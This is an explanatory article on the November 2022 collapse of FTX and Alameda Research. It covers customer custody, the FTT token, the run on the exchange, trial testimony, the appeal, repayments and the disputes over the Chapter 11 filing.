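# The collapse and Chapter 11 filing of FTX, November to December 2022

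## FTX, Alameda Research and the rules of bankruptcy

FTX was a group of companies that ran two cryptocurrency exchanges, online markets where customers buy, sell and store digital tokens such as bitcoin. Sam Bankman-Fried, an American trader, founded it in 2019 with Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, and in January 2022 investors valued the larger exchange at $32 billion. On 2 November 2022 a news report raised doubts about Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also controlled. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and on 11 November FTX, Alameda and more than a hundred affiliated companies filed for bankruptcy in the United States. The failure also had effects outside finance, because Bankman-Fried had promised to give away most of what he earned and was already funding grants to people working on AI safety and other long-term risks.

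Before 2 November, outsiders knew the two firms largely through the firms' own terms of service, a paper advertising FTX's token, and testimony to Congress. Such documents describe how a business is meant to work but are poor evidence of whether it works that way.

### What an exchange holds for its customers

Whoever holds the private key to a crypto token controls it. The key is a secret number that authorises transfers on the blockchain, the shared ledger that records who holds what. A customer who deposits bitcoin at an exchange sends it to a wallet whose key the exchange keeps, and receives an entry in the exchange's own accounts in return. Trades between customers change these entries but not the blockchain. In February 2022, Bankman-Fried told the Senate agriculture committee that all of FTX's trading, about $15 billion a day, happened this way (*Testimony of Sam Bankman-Fried*, 2022).

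FTX pooled its customers' tokens in shared wallets and kept most of them offline to guard against theft. Customers could look up their balances at any hour, but they had no comparable view of the wallets, so they had to take FTX's word that it still held what it owed them. A policy paper attached to the testimony stated that FTX regularly checked customers' balances against the assets it held, and that as a general principle it kept those assets apart from its own. Mixing customers' assets with those of a firm or its affiliate is called commingling.

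Fortune's *FTX users may be in a better position to reclaim their assets* (2022) quotes the terms of both exchanges, under which customers kept title to their tokens. The international exchange's terms added that the company would not lend the tokens out. Title matters when an exchange fails because creditors share only what the company owns. Travers Smith, a London law firm, noted that English law, which governed the international terms, can treat crypto-assets as property held on trust, and that a customer who proved such a trust might take the tokens out of the pool for creditors. This is harder to prove when thousands of customers' tokens sit in one wallet. The terms gave weaker protection for ordinary money. A customer who paid in dollars received "e-money", redeemable at any time, which is a promise of repayment.

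### Two exchanges under one name

FTX Trading Ltd., a company registered in Antigua and Barbuda and headquartered in the Bahamas, ran the international exchange, FTX.com. The exchange opened in May 2019 and blocked users in the United States. Bankman-Fried said that about 45% of its customers were in Asia and 25% in the European Union. Customers could trade roughly a hundred tokens, as well as derivatives, which are contracts whose value follows a token's price without the trader having to own the token.

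FTX US, which West Realm Shires Inc. owned, was a separate exchange for American customers. It opened in 2020 and had about a million users in early 2022. It listed far fewer tokens than FTX.com and did not offer leveraged trading, which uses borrowed money. On paper, a shortfall at FTX.com did not affect FTX US customers, though the two businesses shared a founder and a brand. Press reports had also described Americans using virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, to reach FTX.com.

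Neither exchange was registered with the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), according to a staff memorandum for the House Financial Services Committee's *Investigating the Collapse of FTX, Part I* (2022). FTX US had registered with the Treasury as a money services business and held state licences. A sister company, FTX US Derivatives, held CFTC licences and sold bitcoin and ether contracts to Americans, with the full value of each contract set aside in advance. Shroff and Reavis (2024) therefore overstate the restrictions in *Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX*, an MIT teaching case, when they write that American rules prohibited crypto derivatives.

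### Margin trading and automatic liquidation

FTX.com also let customers trade on margin. A trader put up collateral (assets that a lender may sell if the borrower does not repay) and borrowed more from other customers who had chosen to lend. Traders could control up to 20 times their collateral, a minimum margin of 5%, but FTX set lower limits for large positions.

Suppose a customer with $1,000 borrows $9,000 and buys $10,000 of bitcoin, and the exchange requires the customer's own stake to be at least 5% of the position. If bitcoin falls 4%, the position is worth $9,600 and the stake is $600, or 6.25%, so the exchange doesn't sell anything. If bitcoin falls 6%, the position is worth $9,400 and the stake is $400, or 4.3%. The exchange's software then sells $1,400 of the bitcoin and repays that much of the loan, leaving an $8,000 position, a $7,600 debt and a stake of exactly 5%. The customer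 has lost $600, and the lenders have lost nothing.

If the price drops 12% before the software can act, the bitcoin sells for $8,800 against a debt of $9,000, and the lenders or the exchange lose the remaining $200. FTX relied on speed to reduce this risk. In a submission to the CFTC, the company described software that recalculated each customer's margin every 30 seconds, day and night, and sold in stages instead of closing the whole position. This protects lenders as long as it covers every large account and the market can absorb the sales near the quoted price.

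### Alameda Research

Bankman-Fried set up Alameda in 2017, after leaving the trading firm Jane Street and before FTX existed. Its first business was arbitrage, buying an asset in one market and selling it at a higher price in another. Shroff and Reavis describe bitcoin being bought in the United States and sold in Japan for about 10% more. Alameda later made loans and venture investments, and it became a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that other traders can always find someone to trade with. A new exchange badly needs a market maker, and Alameda was the main one on FTX.com when the exchange opened.

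The connection was public. Binance's *FTX Token (FTT)* (2020), a page published by a rival exchange that then owned part of FTX, described FTX as an exchange "built by Alameda Research". The owner of the market also owned one of its biggest traders, which raised the concern that he might let that trader see other customers' orders or escape the rules that bound them. Both firms denied that Alameda had such advantages. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2022) against Wang and Caroline Ellison, Alameda's chief executive, Bankman-Fried told the *Wall Street Journal* in July 2022 that nobody had privileged access, and Ellison told Bloomberg in September that Alameda was "at arm's length" and got the same treatment as other market makers. On 1 November 2022 the public had no accounts from either firm to check these statements against.

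### FTT, a token tied to its issuer

In 2019 FTX created 350 million units of its own token, FTT, and set aside half for itself. It sold some to early investors at between 10 and 80 cents and listed the token that July at $1. The price peaked near $80 in September 2021. FTT gave holders a discount on trading fees but, unlike a share, no claim on FTX's profits or assets. According to CoinDesk's *FTX Token*, the discount in May 2022 began at 3% for anyone with more than $100 of FTT and rose to 60% for those with more than $5 million.

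The second support for the price was a buy-back programme. FTX pledged to spend a third of its trading fees on FTT and to "burn", or permanently destroy, what it bought until half of all the tokens were gone. Shroff and Reavis put FTX's cut at 0.02% of most transactions. At February's trading volume of $15 billion a day, that is roughly $3 million in daily fees, of which $1 million would go to FTT, or about $365 million a year. *Crypto Exchange Tokens* (Garratt and van Oordt, 2024) puts the market value of FTT on 31 October 2022 at $3.41 billion, so a year of buy-backs at that rate would have equalled about a tenth of that value.

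Garratt and van Oordt also model who holds such a token. Users hold it for the discounts. Investors, who have no use for discounts, hold it only if buy-backs push the price up fast enough to pay them for waiting and for the risk that the exchange collapses. In symbols, investors stay in when

*Y* / *X* > *r* + *λ* − *g*

where *Y* is the yearly spending on buy-backs, *X* the dollar value of the tokens that users want, *r* the return that investors require, *λ* the yearly risk of collapse and *g* the growth rate of user demand. An exchange in trouble does badly on nearly every term. Its fees shrink, so *Y* falls; *λ* rises; *g* drops or turns negative. The model holds these quantities steady over time and so does not describe a panic, but it shows how much of FTT's price rested on confidence in FTX.

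The token was therefore weak collateral for a loan to Alameda. Collateral protects a lender when the borrower cannot pay. Alameda shared an owner with FTX and did much of its business there, so it was most likely to default when FTX was also in trouble and the token's fee discount and buy-backs were losing their value. A lender holding bitcoin would have had collateral whose price did not depend on one company. In Fortune's *How FTX own token FTT was the final nail in its coffin* (2022), Michael Safai of the trading firm Dexterity Capital called such borrowing "using printed money to access hard money".

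The size of Alameda's FTT holding made matters worse, because selling a large block would have driven the price down. Blockworks' *FTX Native Token FTT Plunges Following Takeover News* notes that FTT traded on only a handful of exchanges, chiefly FTX itself. Bankman-Fried knew that large positions in thinly traded tokens can move the market. He warned of this in October 2022, when he wrote about the manipulation of a token on another platform and distinguished an asset's "current price" from its "fair price". In his February testimony, he had suggested counting bitcoin, which is far more widely traded than FTT, at half its market price when it backs a stablecoin, a token meant to hold a value of one dollar. The public learned how much FTT Alameda owned, and how much it had borrowed against it, only when its balance sheet leaked on 2 November.

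### Illiquid or insolvent

News reports often blur the difference between illiquidity and insolvency. A firm is illiquid when it cannot pay what is due now, even if its assets exceed its debts. It is insolvent when it owes more than its assets are worth.

An exchange that owes its customers $100 million on demand, and holds $30 million in cash and $90 million in shares of private companies, is illiquid if customers ask for $50 million today. It cannot pay them yet, but its assets are worth $120 million, so a loan of a few months would let it repay everyone. If the same exchange held $60 million in cash and $20 million in shares, it could pay the $50 million at once, but it would be insolvent because its assets would total only $80 million. The last customers to withdraw would bear the $20 million loss.

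An illiquid exchange can prove insolvent if its assets sell for less than their quoted price. If the $90 million consists of the exchange's own token at its quoted price, and a real sale would bring in $40 million, the exchange has $70 million to meet debts of $100 million. Its managers can keep calling this a liquidity problem as long as they use the quoted price. An exchange that keeps every customer's assets, one for one, faces neither danger from a rush of withdrawals. FTX's terms of service described roughly that kind of exchange, except for assets that customers had agreed to lend.

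### Earning to give

Bankman-Fried said he was making money to give it away. As a student at MIT he had taken up effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and in particular its idea of "earning to give", which means taking a lucrative job and donating much of the income. Shroff and Reavis report that he gave away half his salary at Jane Street, and that most of Alameda's early recruits came from the same movement. By February 2022, according to his testimony, FTX had pledged 1% of its net fee revenue to charity, its founders had pledged most of what they made, and the company, its affiliates and its staff had given more than $50 million. That same month the FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund, a grant programme to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The larger pledges were of future wealth, which depended heavily on the value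 of FTX and Alameda.

### The vocabulary of bankruptcy

Chapter 11 is the part of US bankruptcy law under which a company reorganises or sells itself under court supervision. The business does not have to close, and its existing managers, or new ones, normally stay in charge. Each company in the case is called a debtor. A corporate group can include both debtors and companies outside the case, and each debtor has its own assets and creditors.

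The petition date, the day a company files for bankruptcy, separates its old debts from the bills it runs up during the case. The old debts must generally wait until the court divides the assets, and US law generally values creditors' claims as of that date. Filing also triggers an automatic stay, which forbids anyone to seize the debtor's property outside the bankruptcy court. Customers' withdrawals from an exchange therefore stop, including withdrawals of tokens they believe are their own, until the court decides who owns them.

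In the Bahamas, as in many places with English-style law, a court can appoint a provisional liquidator to take control of a company before deciding whether to wind it up. An American court can recognise such a foreign proceeding under Chapter 15 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which allows the foreign liquidator to ask for help with assets and records in the United States. When companies in one group file in different countries, two sets of officials may claim the same property.

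In a clawback, a bankrupt company recovers money it paid out before it filed for bankruptcy. It usually seeks the money from creditors who were paid ahead of others in the 90 days before the filing, and from people who gave the company nothing of similar value in return. The second group includes recipients of gifts. If a company was already insolvent when it made a donation, its creditors may be able to recover the money even from a charity that accepted it in good faith.

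## The run on FTX, 2 to 10 November: leaked accounts, market record and trial testimony

On 2 November 2022 the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk published *Divisions in Sam Bankman-Fried's Crypto Empire Blur*, in which the reporter Ian Allison described a private balance sheet of Alameda Research. It listed assets of $14.6 billion and liabilities of $8 billion, nearly all of them loans, as of 30 June. The largest asset was $3.66 billion of "unlocked" FTT, tokens that Alameda was free to sell. The third largest was $2.16 billion of "FTT collateral".

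Those two entries add up to $5.82 billion, or about 40% of Alameda's assets. The FTT equalled about 88% of Alameda's $6.6 billion net equity (assets minus debts), or 84% after subtracting the $292 million of FTT that Alameda owed. FTX's website listed the value of all FTT in circulation as $5.1 billion, less than the value Alameda gave for its own holding. This was possible because only about 197 million of the 350 million tokens were circulating, but Alameda held far more FTT than buyers would have taken near the quoted price.

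The other assets were almost as hard to sell. Alameda had $134 million in cash and $3.37 billion of "crypto held", which together would have covered less than half of its $7.4 billion in loans. In 2023 CoinDesk's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Empire Was Crushed by This Infamous Balance Sheet* reported that Alameda counted about $800 million of Serum, a token FTX's own programmers had created, and nearly $600 million of tokens from Oxygen and Maps.me, two startups it had funded. FTX's bankruptcy stranded 95% of the supply of the Oxygen and Maps.me tokens, which suggests that outsiders were trading very few of them.

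Allison cautioned that the document might cover only part of Alameda and that holding FTT was not improper in itself. Allison also noted that some values might be too low, because Alameda's footnote said it counted locked tokens, which it could not yet sell, at half their market value. The figures were four months old. Allison did not report that Alameda had used customers' money.

### From Binance's announcement to the end of the rescue

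The report made investors uneasy, but according to Financial Advisor's *Risky Business*, panic did not fully set in until Sunday, 6 November. That day Changpeng Zhao, the chief executive of the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its remaining FTT because of "recent revelations". Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, replied on Twitter within minutes that Alameda would "happily buy it all from you today at $22". According to the journalist Molly White, Ellison later testified that Bankman-Fried had told her to make the offer and, earlier, to buy FTT whenever its price was falling. The offer gave traders a price to watch and made some wonder why Alameda needed to defend that price.

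On 7 November Bankman-Fried posted on Twitter that FTX and its assets were fine. The same day FTX's general counsel, Can Sun, looked at a spreadsheet showing that the exchange was $7 billion short of what it needed to pay withdrawals, according to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Can Sun Testimony & Transcripts*.

FTT fell below $22 on 8 November. Bankman-Fried told staff that customers had withdrawn about $6 billion in 72 hours, and FTX stopped processing most withdrawals. In testimony reproduced in the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Samuel Bankman-Fried — Direct/Cross (Part 4)*, he said he had asked Zhao for help on the night of 7 to 8 November. Later on the 8th, Binance signed a non-binding letter of intent to buy FTX.com, which allowed it to withdraw from the deal after inspecting the accounts. Young notes in *The Epic Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Exchange*, a timeline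 of the week, that the announcement briefly calmed the market.

Binance's deal to buy FTX failed in about a day. CoinDesk reported on 9 November that Binance was leaning against the purchase after a few hours with FTX's books. Binance then officially withdrew, citing the results of its own checks, news reports that FTX had mishandled customers' funds, and reported investigations by US agencies.

Bankman-Fried kept looking for money elsewhere. Justin Sun, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, hinted at a rescue but gave no details. The investment firm Apollo considered putting in a few billion dollars. Bankman-Fried testified that he sent Apollo a spreadsheet that listed an $8 billion liability, and that Apollo asked what rules had governed the account behind that number. No rescue followed. On 10 November he announced that Alameda was winding down, and the Bahamian regulator froze FTX assets.

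FTX also showed prospective investors a balance sheet with about $9 billion of liabilities. It listed $9.6 billion of assets, made up of $0.9 billion of liquid assets, $5.5 billion of less liquid assets and $3.2 billion of illiquid ones. This left a surplus of about $0.6 billion, but FTX could pay only a tenth of its liabilities immediately. The less liquid assets were largely tokens such as FTT and Serum, and a fall of about 11% in the value of these assets would have wiped out the surplus.

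If FTX had sold its less liquid assets for half their listed value and everything else for full value, it would have had $6.85 billion ($2.75 billion from the less liquid assets, plus $0.9 billion and $3.2 billion from the rest). That would have left it $2.15 billion short, with about 76 cents for each dollar it owed. FTT had already lost most of its value by the time investors were looking at the listed values.

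### Whether Binance caused the failure

Binance stood to gain from a rival's troubles, and the order of events fits the view that it caused the collapse. Allison's report had been public for four days when Zhao announced that Binance would sell its FTT, and FTX was still paying withdrawals. The announcement gave every other FTT holder notice of a large sale. When Binance then abandoned its purchase of FTX, customers learned that a potential buyer had examined the company's accounts and withdrawn. The fall in FTT also hurt FTX directly by reducing the value of assets that Alameda could have used to repay it.

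Binance probably determined which week FTX failed, but it did not create the $7 billion shortfall. An exchange that holds all of its customers' assets can return $6 billion, whatever a competitor announces. The shortfall appeared in Can Sun's spreadsheet before Binance had inspected anything, and trial witnesses dated Alameda's debt to customers to months earlier.

FTX's earlier attempts to raise money give little reason to think that more time would have helped it do so. White's *The FTX trial, day six* reports Ellison's testimony that Bankman-Fried talked in October about selling FTX shares to outside investors, chiefly the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. No such sale seems to have happened.

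### How Alameda came to use customers' money

The market record shows when people lost confidence in FTX, but it does not show where the money was. The main evidence for that is the testimony at Bankman-Fried's trial in October 2023, which Judge Barrington Parker (2026) summarised for the federal appeals court in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*. After a conviction, appeals courts read the evidence in the light most favourable to the government, so the summary does not weigh both sides neutrally, but it does record what each witness swore to.

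Customers who wired dollars to FTX often sent them to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, including one held by a subsidiary called North Dimension. FTX credited the customers with the dollars and recorded Alameda's debt in an internal account, "fiat@". Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, told the jury that customers thought they had deposited money at FTX when some of it "went into Alameda's bank account instead".

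Alameda could also withdraw assets that the exchange did hold. Wang testified that he and Bankman-Fried wrote FTX's software to let Alameda's balance fall below zero and to give it a $65 billion line of credit. Alameda, the exchange's largest customer, was also exempt from the automatic selling that FTX had advertised to regulators as a safeguard. Can Sun testified that he tried to replace this exemption after learning of it, but FTX had not made the change when it collapsed.

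Alameda's net assets had fallen from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to about $10 billion in June 2022, as Parker recounts, and its lenders began to ask for their money back. Many of the loans were open-term, meaning the lender could demand repayment at any time, but Alameda had put much of the money into investments it could not sell quickly. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay the lenders, and that both of them knew this meant using FTX customers' funds.

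Ellison also described hiding Alameda's debt to FTX customers. Blockworks' *He said, she said* reports her testimony that it was about $10 billion in mid-June. When Genesis, a large lender, asked for an updated balance sheet, she prepared seven "alternative" versions for Bankman-Fried to choose from. In the one he chose, she had folded the customer borrowing into other loans and greatly understated the total. The balance sheet that CoinDesk obtained, dated 30 June, listed total liabilities of only $8 billion. If Ellison's figure is right, the document that set off the run probably left out much of what Alameda owed.

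Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, testified that Alameda owed FTX $13 billion when he learned of the debt in September 2022, and that Bankman-Fried was "unsurprised" when they discussed it. The Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Nishad Singh Testimony & Transcripts* adds that Singh objected in November to the proposed public assurances and said the claim that FTX was fine was false. Singh himself admitted making backdated entries that lifted FTX's reported 2021 revenue above $1 billion.

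The sums in the testimony vary because they measure different things. The Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Caroline Ellison Testimony & Transcripts* gives about $14 billion as the total that Alameda took from customers, some of which it repaid. The $10 billion and $13 billion are debts at particular dates. Can Sun's $7 billion is the amount FTX was short for withdrawals on 7 November. The $8 billion that news reports usually cite as the gap matches both the liability on the spreadsheet for Apollo and the judge's later estimate of customers' losses.

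Ellison, Wang and Singh all testified under cooperation agreements, which gave them a reason to help the prosecution. The strongest support for their account predates those agreements. Christian Drappi, an Alameda engineer, testified about a staff meeting during the crisis that someone had secretly recorded. Ellison told employees there that Alameda had repaid its loans with FTX customers' deposits, and when asked who had decided this, she named Bankman-Fried. Fortune (2023) reports that Adam Yedidia, a college friend who worked at FTX, said Bankman-Fried had told him as early as June 2022 that the exchange was "not bulletproof".

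One part of Ellison's evidence helped the defence. Blockworks' *Caroline Ellison told prosecutors SBF might not have known* reports that she told prosecutors in December 2022 that Bankman-Fried might not have known some customers were still wiring money to North Dimension after FTX opened an account in its own name. This concerns only one way Alameda got the money and does not explain the repayments to lenders in June.

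### Bankman-Fried's answer under oath

Bankman-Fried denied defrauding anyone or taking customers' funds. He told the jury that his biggest mistake was running FTX without a risk management team or a chief risk officer. He said that Alameda's $8 billion negative balance surprised him when he learned of it in October 2022, but that he still thought customers were safe because he believed Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by about $10 billion, even after counting the $8 billion. He said this was why he posted that FTX's assets were fine. He deleted the post after the market crash cut Alameda's surplus to "only a little bit above" zero.

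Bankman-Fried argued that Alameda could properly borrow some customers' assets, because customers who lent out their tokens or traded on margin had accepted that others would use them. He recalled Can Sun drawing the same distinction as they walked around the Albany resort in the Bahamas that week. But even in Bankman-Fried's account, Sun doubted that the terms of service allowed Alameda to borrow other customers' tokens, and thought that the lent-out assets might not cover all of Alameda's borrowing. Sun remembered the conversation differently, saying that Bankman-Fried asked him for legal justifications, that none he could think of fitted the facts, and that Bankman-Fried did not seem surprised. Sun resigned the next day.

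Neither the jury nor the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, believed Bankman-Fried. Kaplan said at sentencing that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

### The criminal case

Bahamian police arrested Bankman-Fried on 12 December 2022 at the request of the United States, where prosecutors charged him with fraud, conspiracy, money laundering and campaign finance offences. Ellison and Wang pleaded guilty the same month, and Singh pleaded guilty in February 2023. On 2 November 2023, the jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts he was tried on. In March 2024, Judge Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion. Kaplan put customers' losses at about $8 billion, investors' at $1.7 billion and lenders' at $1.3 billion.

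On appeal, Bankman-Fried mainly argued that Kaplan had stopped him from showing that his investments were sound and that everyone would eventually get their money back. Kaplan had compared this argument to that of someone who robs a Federal Reserve bank, spends the money on lottery tickets and claims innocence after winning. The appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026. Parker relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court ruling that fraud does not require an intention to leave the victim poorer. Customers were victims from the moment their money went to Alameda, Parker wrote, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money".

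Kaplan had separately refused a new trial in April. On 10 September 2026 Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to take the case. According to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026), the petition challenges the prosecution's use of evidence about customers' losses and the size of the forfeiture. The government's reply was due on 16 November, and as of late October the court had not set a date to decide whether to hear the case.

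### Later repayment and the question of solvency

The law of fraud does not settle whether FTX was solvent. Bankman-Fried still says it was solvent and only illiquid. In November 2025 he defined solvency as having more assets than liabilities, and wrote that FTX passed this test before, on and after the petition date. His definition is close to the test in US bankruptcy law, which compares a company's debts with its property "at a fair valuation", although White, in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*, calls it his own, novel one. His valuation, however, is in doubt.

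The repayments look like good evidence for him. By its fifth distribution, due to begin on 31 July 2026, the FTX estate listed total payments of 105% on approved customer claims against both exchanges, 103% on general unsecured claims and loans of digital assets, and 120% on a class of "convenience" claims. According to EconoTimes, these rates apply only to approved claims whose holders have passed the estate's checks. Some claims were still in dispute, so not every customer had been paid.

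These percentages also depend on prices from 11 November 2022, near the bottom of the market, which the bankruptcy court used to convert each customer's tokens into dollars. Bitcoin traded near $17,000 that day and passed $100,000 in December 2024. At the 105% rate, a customer who had one bitcoin at FTX would receive about $17,850, less than a fifth of the later price.

Fixing an exchange's debts in dollars at the petition date can make it look solvent later even if it is insolvent. Suppose an exchange owes its customers 100 tokens and holds only 50. If each token is worth $10 on the petition date, the exchange owes $1,000 and has $500. If the price then rises to $25, its tokens are worth $1,250, enough to pay 125% of every claim, although it is still 50 tokens short. FTX's estate gained as token prices recovered, and from private investments such as its stake in the AI company Anthropic.

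The repayments show that much of what Bankman-Fried bought with customers' money had real value, and that customers who expected to lose nearly everything in November 2022 were too pessimistic. They are weak evidence of what those assets would have sold for on the petition date. An exact figure is hard to establish because FTX kept poor records, as its new chief executive, John Ray, told the bankruptcy court. But Bankman-Fried testified that the crash had left Alameda's assets worth only slightly more than its debts. If that estimate used quoted prices for tokens such as FTT and Serum, selling at even a small discount would have made Alameda insolvent.

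## The Chapter 11 filing and the dispute with the Bahamas: the court papers

John J. Ray III became FTX's chief executive before dawn on 11 November 2022. Six days later, he described what he had found inside the company in *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (Ray, 2022), which he filed with the Delaware bankruptcy court under penalty of perjury. Ray had more than 40 years' experience in law and restructuring and had worked on several large corporate failures, including Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 amid accounting fraud. He wrote that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Because he arrived after the events and did not trust the records he worked from, his declaration is better evidence of the state of FTX's records than of how customers' money went missing.

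### The resignation and the filing

As the crisis worsened, FTX hired the consultants Alvarez & Marsal and the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which had advised it before, to plan a restructuring. On the night of 10 November, senior staff negotiated with Bankman-Fried over his resignation and a bankruptcy filing. He consulted several lawyers, including some at Paul, Weiss, and his father, Joseph Bankman, a professor at Stanford Law School. The drafters of a document giving up his control of the companies incorporated comments from his advisers.

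At about 4:30 a.m. Eastern time, Bankman-Fried agreed to resign in a document that made Ray chief executive, with power to appoint directors and put the companies into bankruptcy. Ray's first official act was to authorise the Chapter 11 filings. West Realm Shires Inc., the parent of FTX US, filed on 14 November, bringing the number of debtors to 102.

### Four groups of companies and their accounts

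Ray sorted the companies into four groups, which he called silos, and gave each at least one independent director of its own. Bankman-Fried had controlled all four. The latest balance sheets Ray had were dated 30 September, and he told the court he had no confidence in them.

| Group | Main businesses | Bankman-Fried's share | Recorded assets | Recorded liabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Realm Shires | FTX US, LedgerX | 53% | $1.36 billion | $0.32 billion |
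| Alameda | Alameda Research | 90% | $13.46 billion | $5.09 billion |
| Ventures | Private investments | 67% | $2.01 billion | $2.01 billion |
| Dotcom | FTX.com | 75% | $2.26 billion | $0.47 billion |

On these figures, FTX.com had a surplus of about $1.8 billion five weeks before it ran out of money to pay withdrawals. The balance sheet could show this because it left out the crypto that customers had deposited, both as an asset and as a debt, so any missing crypto would not appear. For example, if an exchange owes its customers 100 bitcoin but holds only 40, leaving out both numbers hides a shortfall of 60 bitcoin.

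Customers' cash was also hard to trace. FTX.com's balance sheet listed no cash held for customers and none owed to them. Alameda's listed $310 million owed to customers but no cash held for them. This fits the later testimony that customers wired dollars to Alameda's bank accounts, but $310 million is far below the billions that witnesses described. Ray's summary of Alameda's accounts also omitted debts between companies in the group, so it did not show what Alameda owed FTX.com.

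About 30% of Alameda's recorded assets, $4.1 billion, were loans to insiders and related companies. The largest was a $2.3 billion loan from an Alameda subsidiary to Paper Bird, another company in the group. Alameda had also lent $1 billion to Bankman-Fried, $543 million to Nishad Singh and $55 million to Ryan Salame, another executive.

Auditors had approved the 2021 accounts of FTX.com and FTX US. Ray advised the court not to rely on either set, and he could not find audited accounts for Alameda.

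### Payments, passwords and private keys

FTX had no in-house accounting department, and Ray's team could not assemble a full list of its employees or find an accurate list of its bank accounts. Staff requested payments in an online chat, where supervisors approved them with personalised emojis. Company money paid for homes in the Bahamas for employees and advisers, some of whom registered the property in their own names. According to the *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024), Sullivan & Cromwell later traced 35 Bahamian properties, which cost more than $231 million, to FTX money.

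Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang controlled access to the crypto held by FTX's main businesses. An unsecured group email account served as the master login to private keys and other sensitive data for the group's companies around the world. Shared access like this makes theft easier and it harder to tell afterwards who moved the money. FTX also did not check its records against the blockchain daily, so a discrepancy could go unnoticed.

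Ray's declaration also listed software that concealed the misuse of customers' funds, and Alameda's secret exemption from parts of FTX.com's automatic liquidation system. The declaration included no evidence for either, but trial testimony later confirmed the exemption.

Ray believed that many FTX employees, including some senior executives, had not known about the shortfall, and that some of them were among the people it hurt most.

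### The first count of assets, and the theft

Ray's team found about $564 million in cash across the group on the petition date. Only $170 million of this belonged to companies in Chapter 11, and $96 million of that was unrestricted. LedgerX, a licensed derivatives business that stayed out of the bankruptcy, held $303 million, most of it restricted. The team had also moved about $740 million of crypto into new offline wallets, but could not yet tell which group of companies owned it. After six days, Ray had located about $1.3 billion in cash and crypto, compared with customer losses that the trial judge later put at about $8 billion. By mid-December he had secured more than $1 billion of digital assets.

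Ray reported at least $372 million of unauthorised transfers, which began on the day of the filing. Early press estimates were higher, partly because the largest included tokens that FTX's own staff and advisers were moving to safety that night while thieves took others. On the blockchain, both kinds of transfer looked like money leaving FTX. The analysis firm Elliptic estimated that $663 million had left, of which about $477 million was probably stolen. In January 2023 Ray's team raised its figure to about $415 million, including some $90 million from FTX US.

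In January 2024, US prosecutors charged three people over a series of "SIM swaps", in which a criminal persuades a phone company to move someone's number to another phone and so receives that person's security codes. One victim was an unnamed company that lost more than $400 million on 11 and 12 November 2022. The dates and amount match the theft from FTX, and press reports identified FTX as the victim. Many people had suspected an insider. The indictment did not name the accomplices who moved the crypto.

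### Whether FTX had to file

Bankman-Fried soon regretted the filing. He has said that he was pressed into it by Sullivan & Cromwell and by Ryne Miller, the general counsel of FTX US and a former lawyer at the firm. He has also said that FTX US was solvent and should have stayed out. Daniel Friedberg, FTX's former senior lawyer, alleged that Miller wanted an American bankruptcy so that Sullivan & Cromwell would get the work, and that FTX US was included because it had the cash to pay the firm's retainer.

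In *Testimony of Mr. John J. Ray III*, Ray (2022) told the House Financial Services Committee on 13 December that FTX US had not operated independently of FTX.com. He wrote that the filing prevented a run on FTX US and gave his team time to find and protect its assets. These are reasons to file even if FTX US was solvent.

Messages from before the filing also weaken Bankman-Fried's claim of solvency. In early November Zach Dexter, the chief executive of FTX US, compared two spreadsheets provided by Bankman-Fried and Wang. One listed $138.5 million in bank balances and the other $184.7 million owed to customers, a shortfall of about $46 million. On 9 November, after Miller had told Bankman-Fried and other executives that he was reporting the problem, FTX US told regulators that it could not immediately match customers' assets to its records. The next day Bankman-Fried wrote publicly that FTX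 US was "100% liquid".

Bankman-Fried said he had closed the gap by transferring $46 million from Alameda. He had actually moved the money between two accounts at FTX US, one of them Alameda's. This reduced what FTX US owed Alameda but brought in no new money to pay other customers. Dexter then realised that the spreadsheets used figures from different dates and counted the company's operating cash as customers' money. Caroline Papadopoulos, the controller of FTX US, called the calculation "nonsense".

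In January 2023 Bankman-Fried wrote that FTX US probably had hundreds of millions of dollars more than it owed customers. His total included cash held by FTX US's parent company and by LedgerX. Sullivan & Cromwell argued that the exchange's customers had no access to this money and that he had also overvalued its tokens. By May 2024 the firm and Alvarez & Marsal estimated the shortfall at $141 million. That estimate should be treated with some caution because Sullivan & Cromwell had advised on the filing and had an interest in defending it, but staff at FTX US had found a shortfall before the bankruptcy filing.

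### The examiner's findings on Sullivan & Cromwell

On 1 December 2022 the US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, asked the court to appoint an independent examiner. Ray's team, the creditors' committee and the Bahamian liquidators opposed the request. The court appointed an examiner, Robert Cleary, only in 2024, after an appeals court ruled that it had to.

Cleary found no evidence that Sullivan & Cromwell had acted improperly over the resignation. Bankman-Fried had his own experienced lawyers, who helped draft the document he signed. Sullivan & Cromwell had recommended Ray, who had worked with one of its lawyers before, but Cleary did not think this created a conflict of interest. He could not determine why Ray became chief executive when the original plan was to make him chief restructuring officer. Cleary also thought the advice to file in the United States was sound,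 partly because Bahamian law has no automatic stay.

Critics also alleged that Sullivan & Cromwell must have known of the fraud from its earlier work for FTX. Another law firm, Quinn Emanuel, investigated this for Ray. It searched about 320,000 documents, reviewed 14,000 and interviewed seven Sullivan & Cromwell partners, and found no sign that they had known of the fraud or ignored warnings. Cleary accepted the result, although some messages had probably been deleted automatically and Quinn Emanuel had not interviewed people outside the firm, such as Miller.

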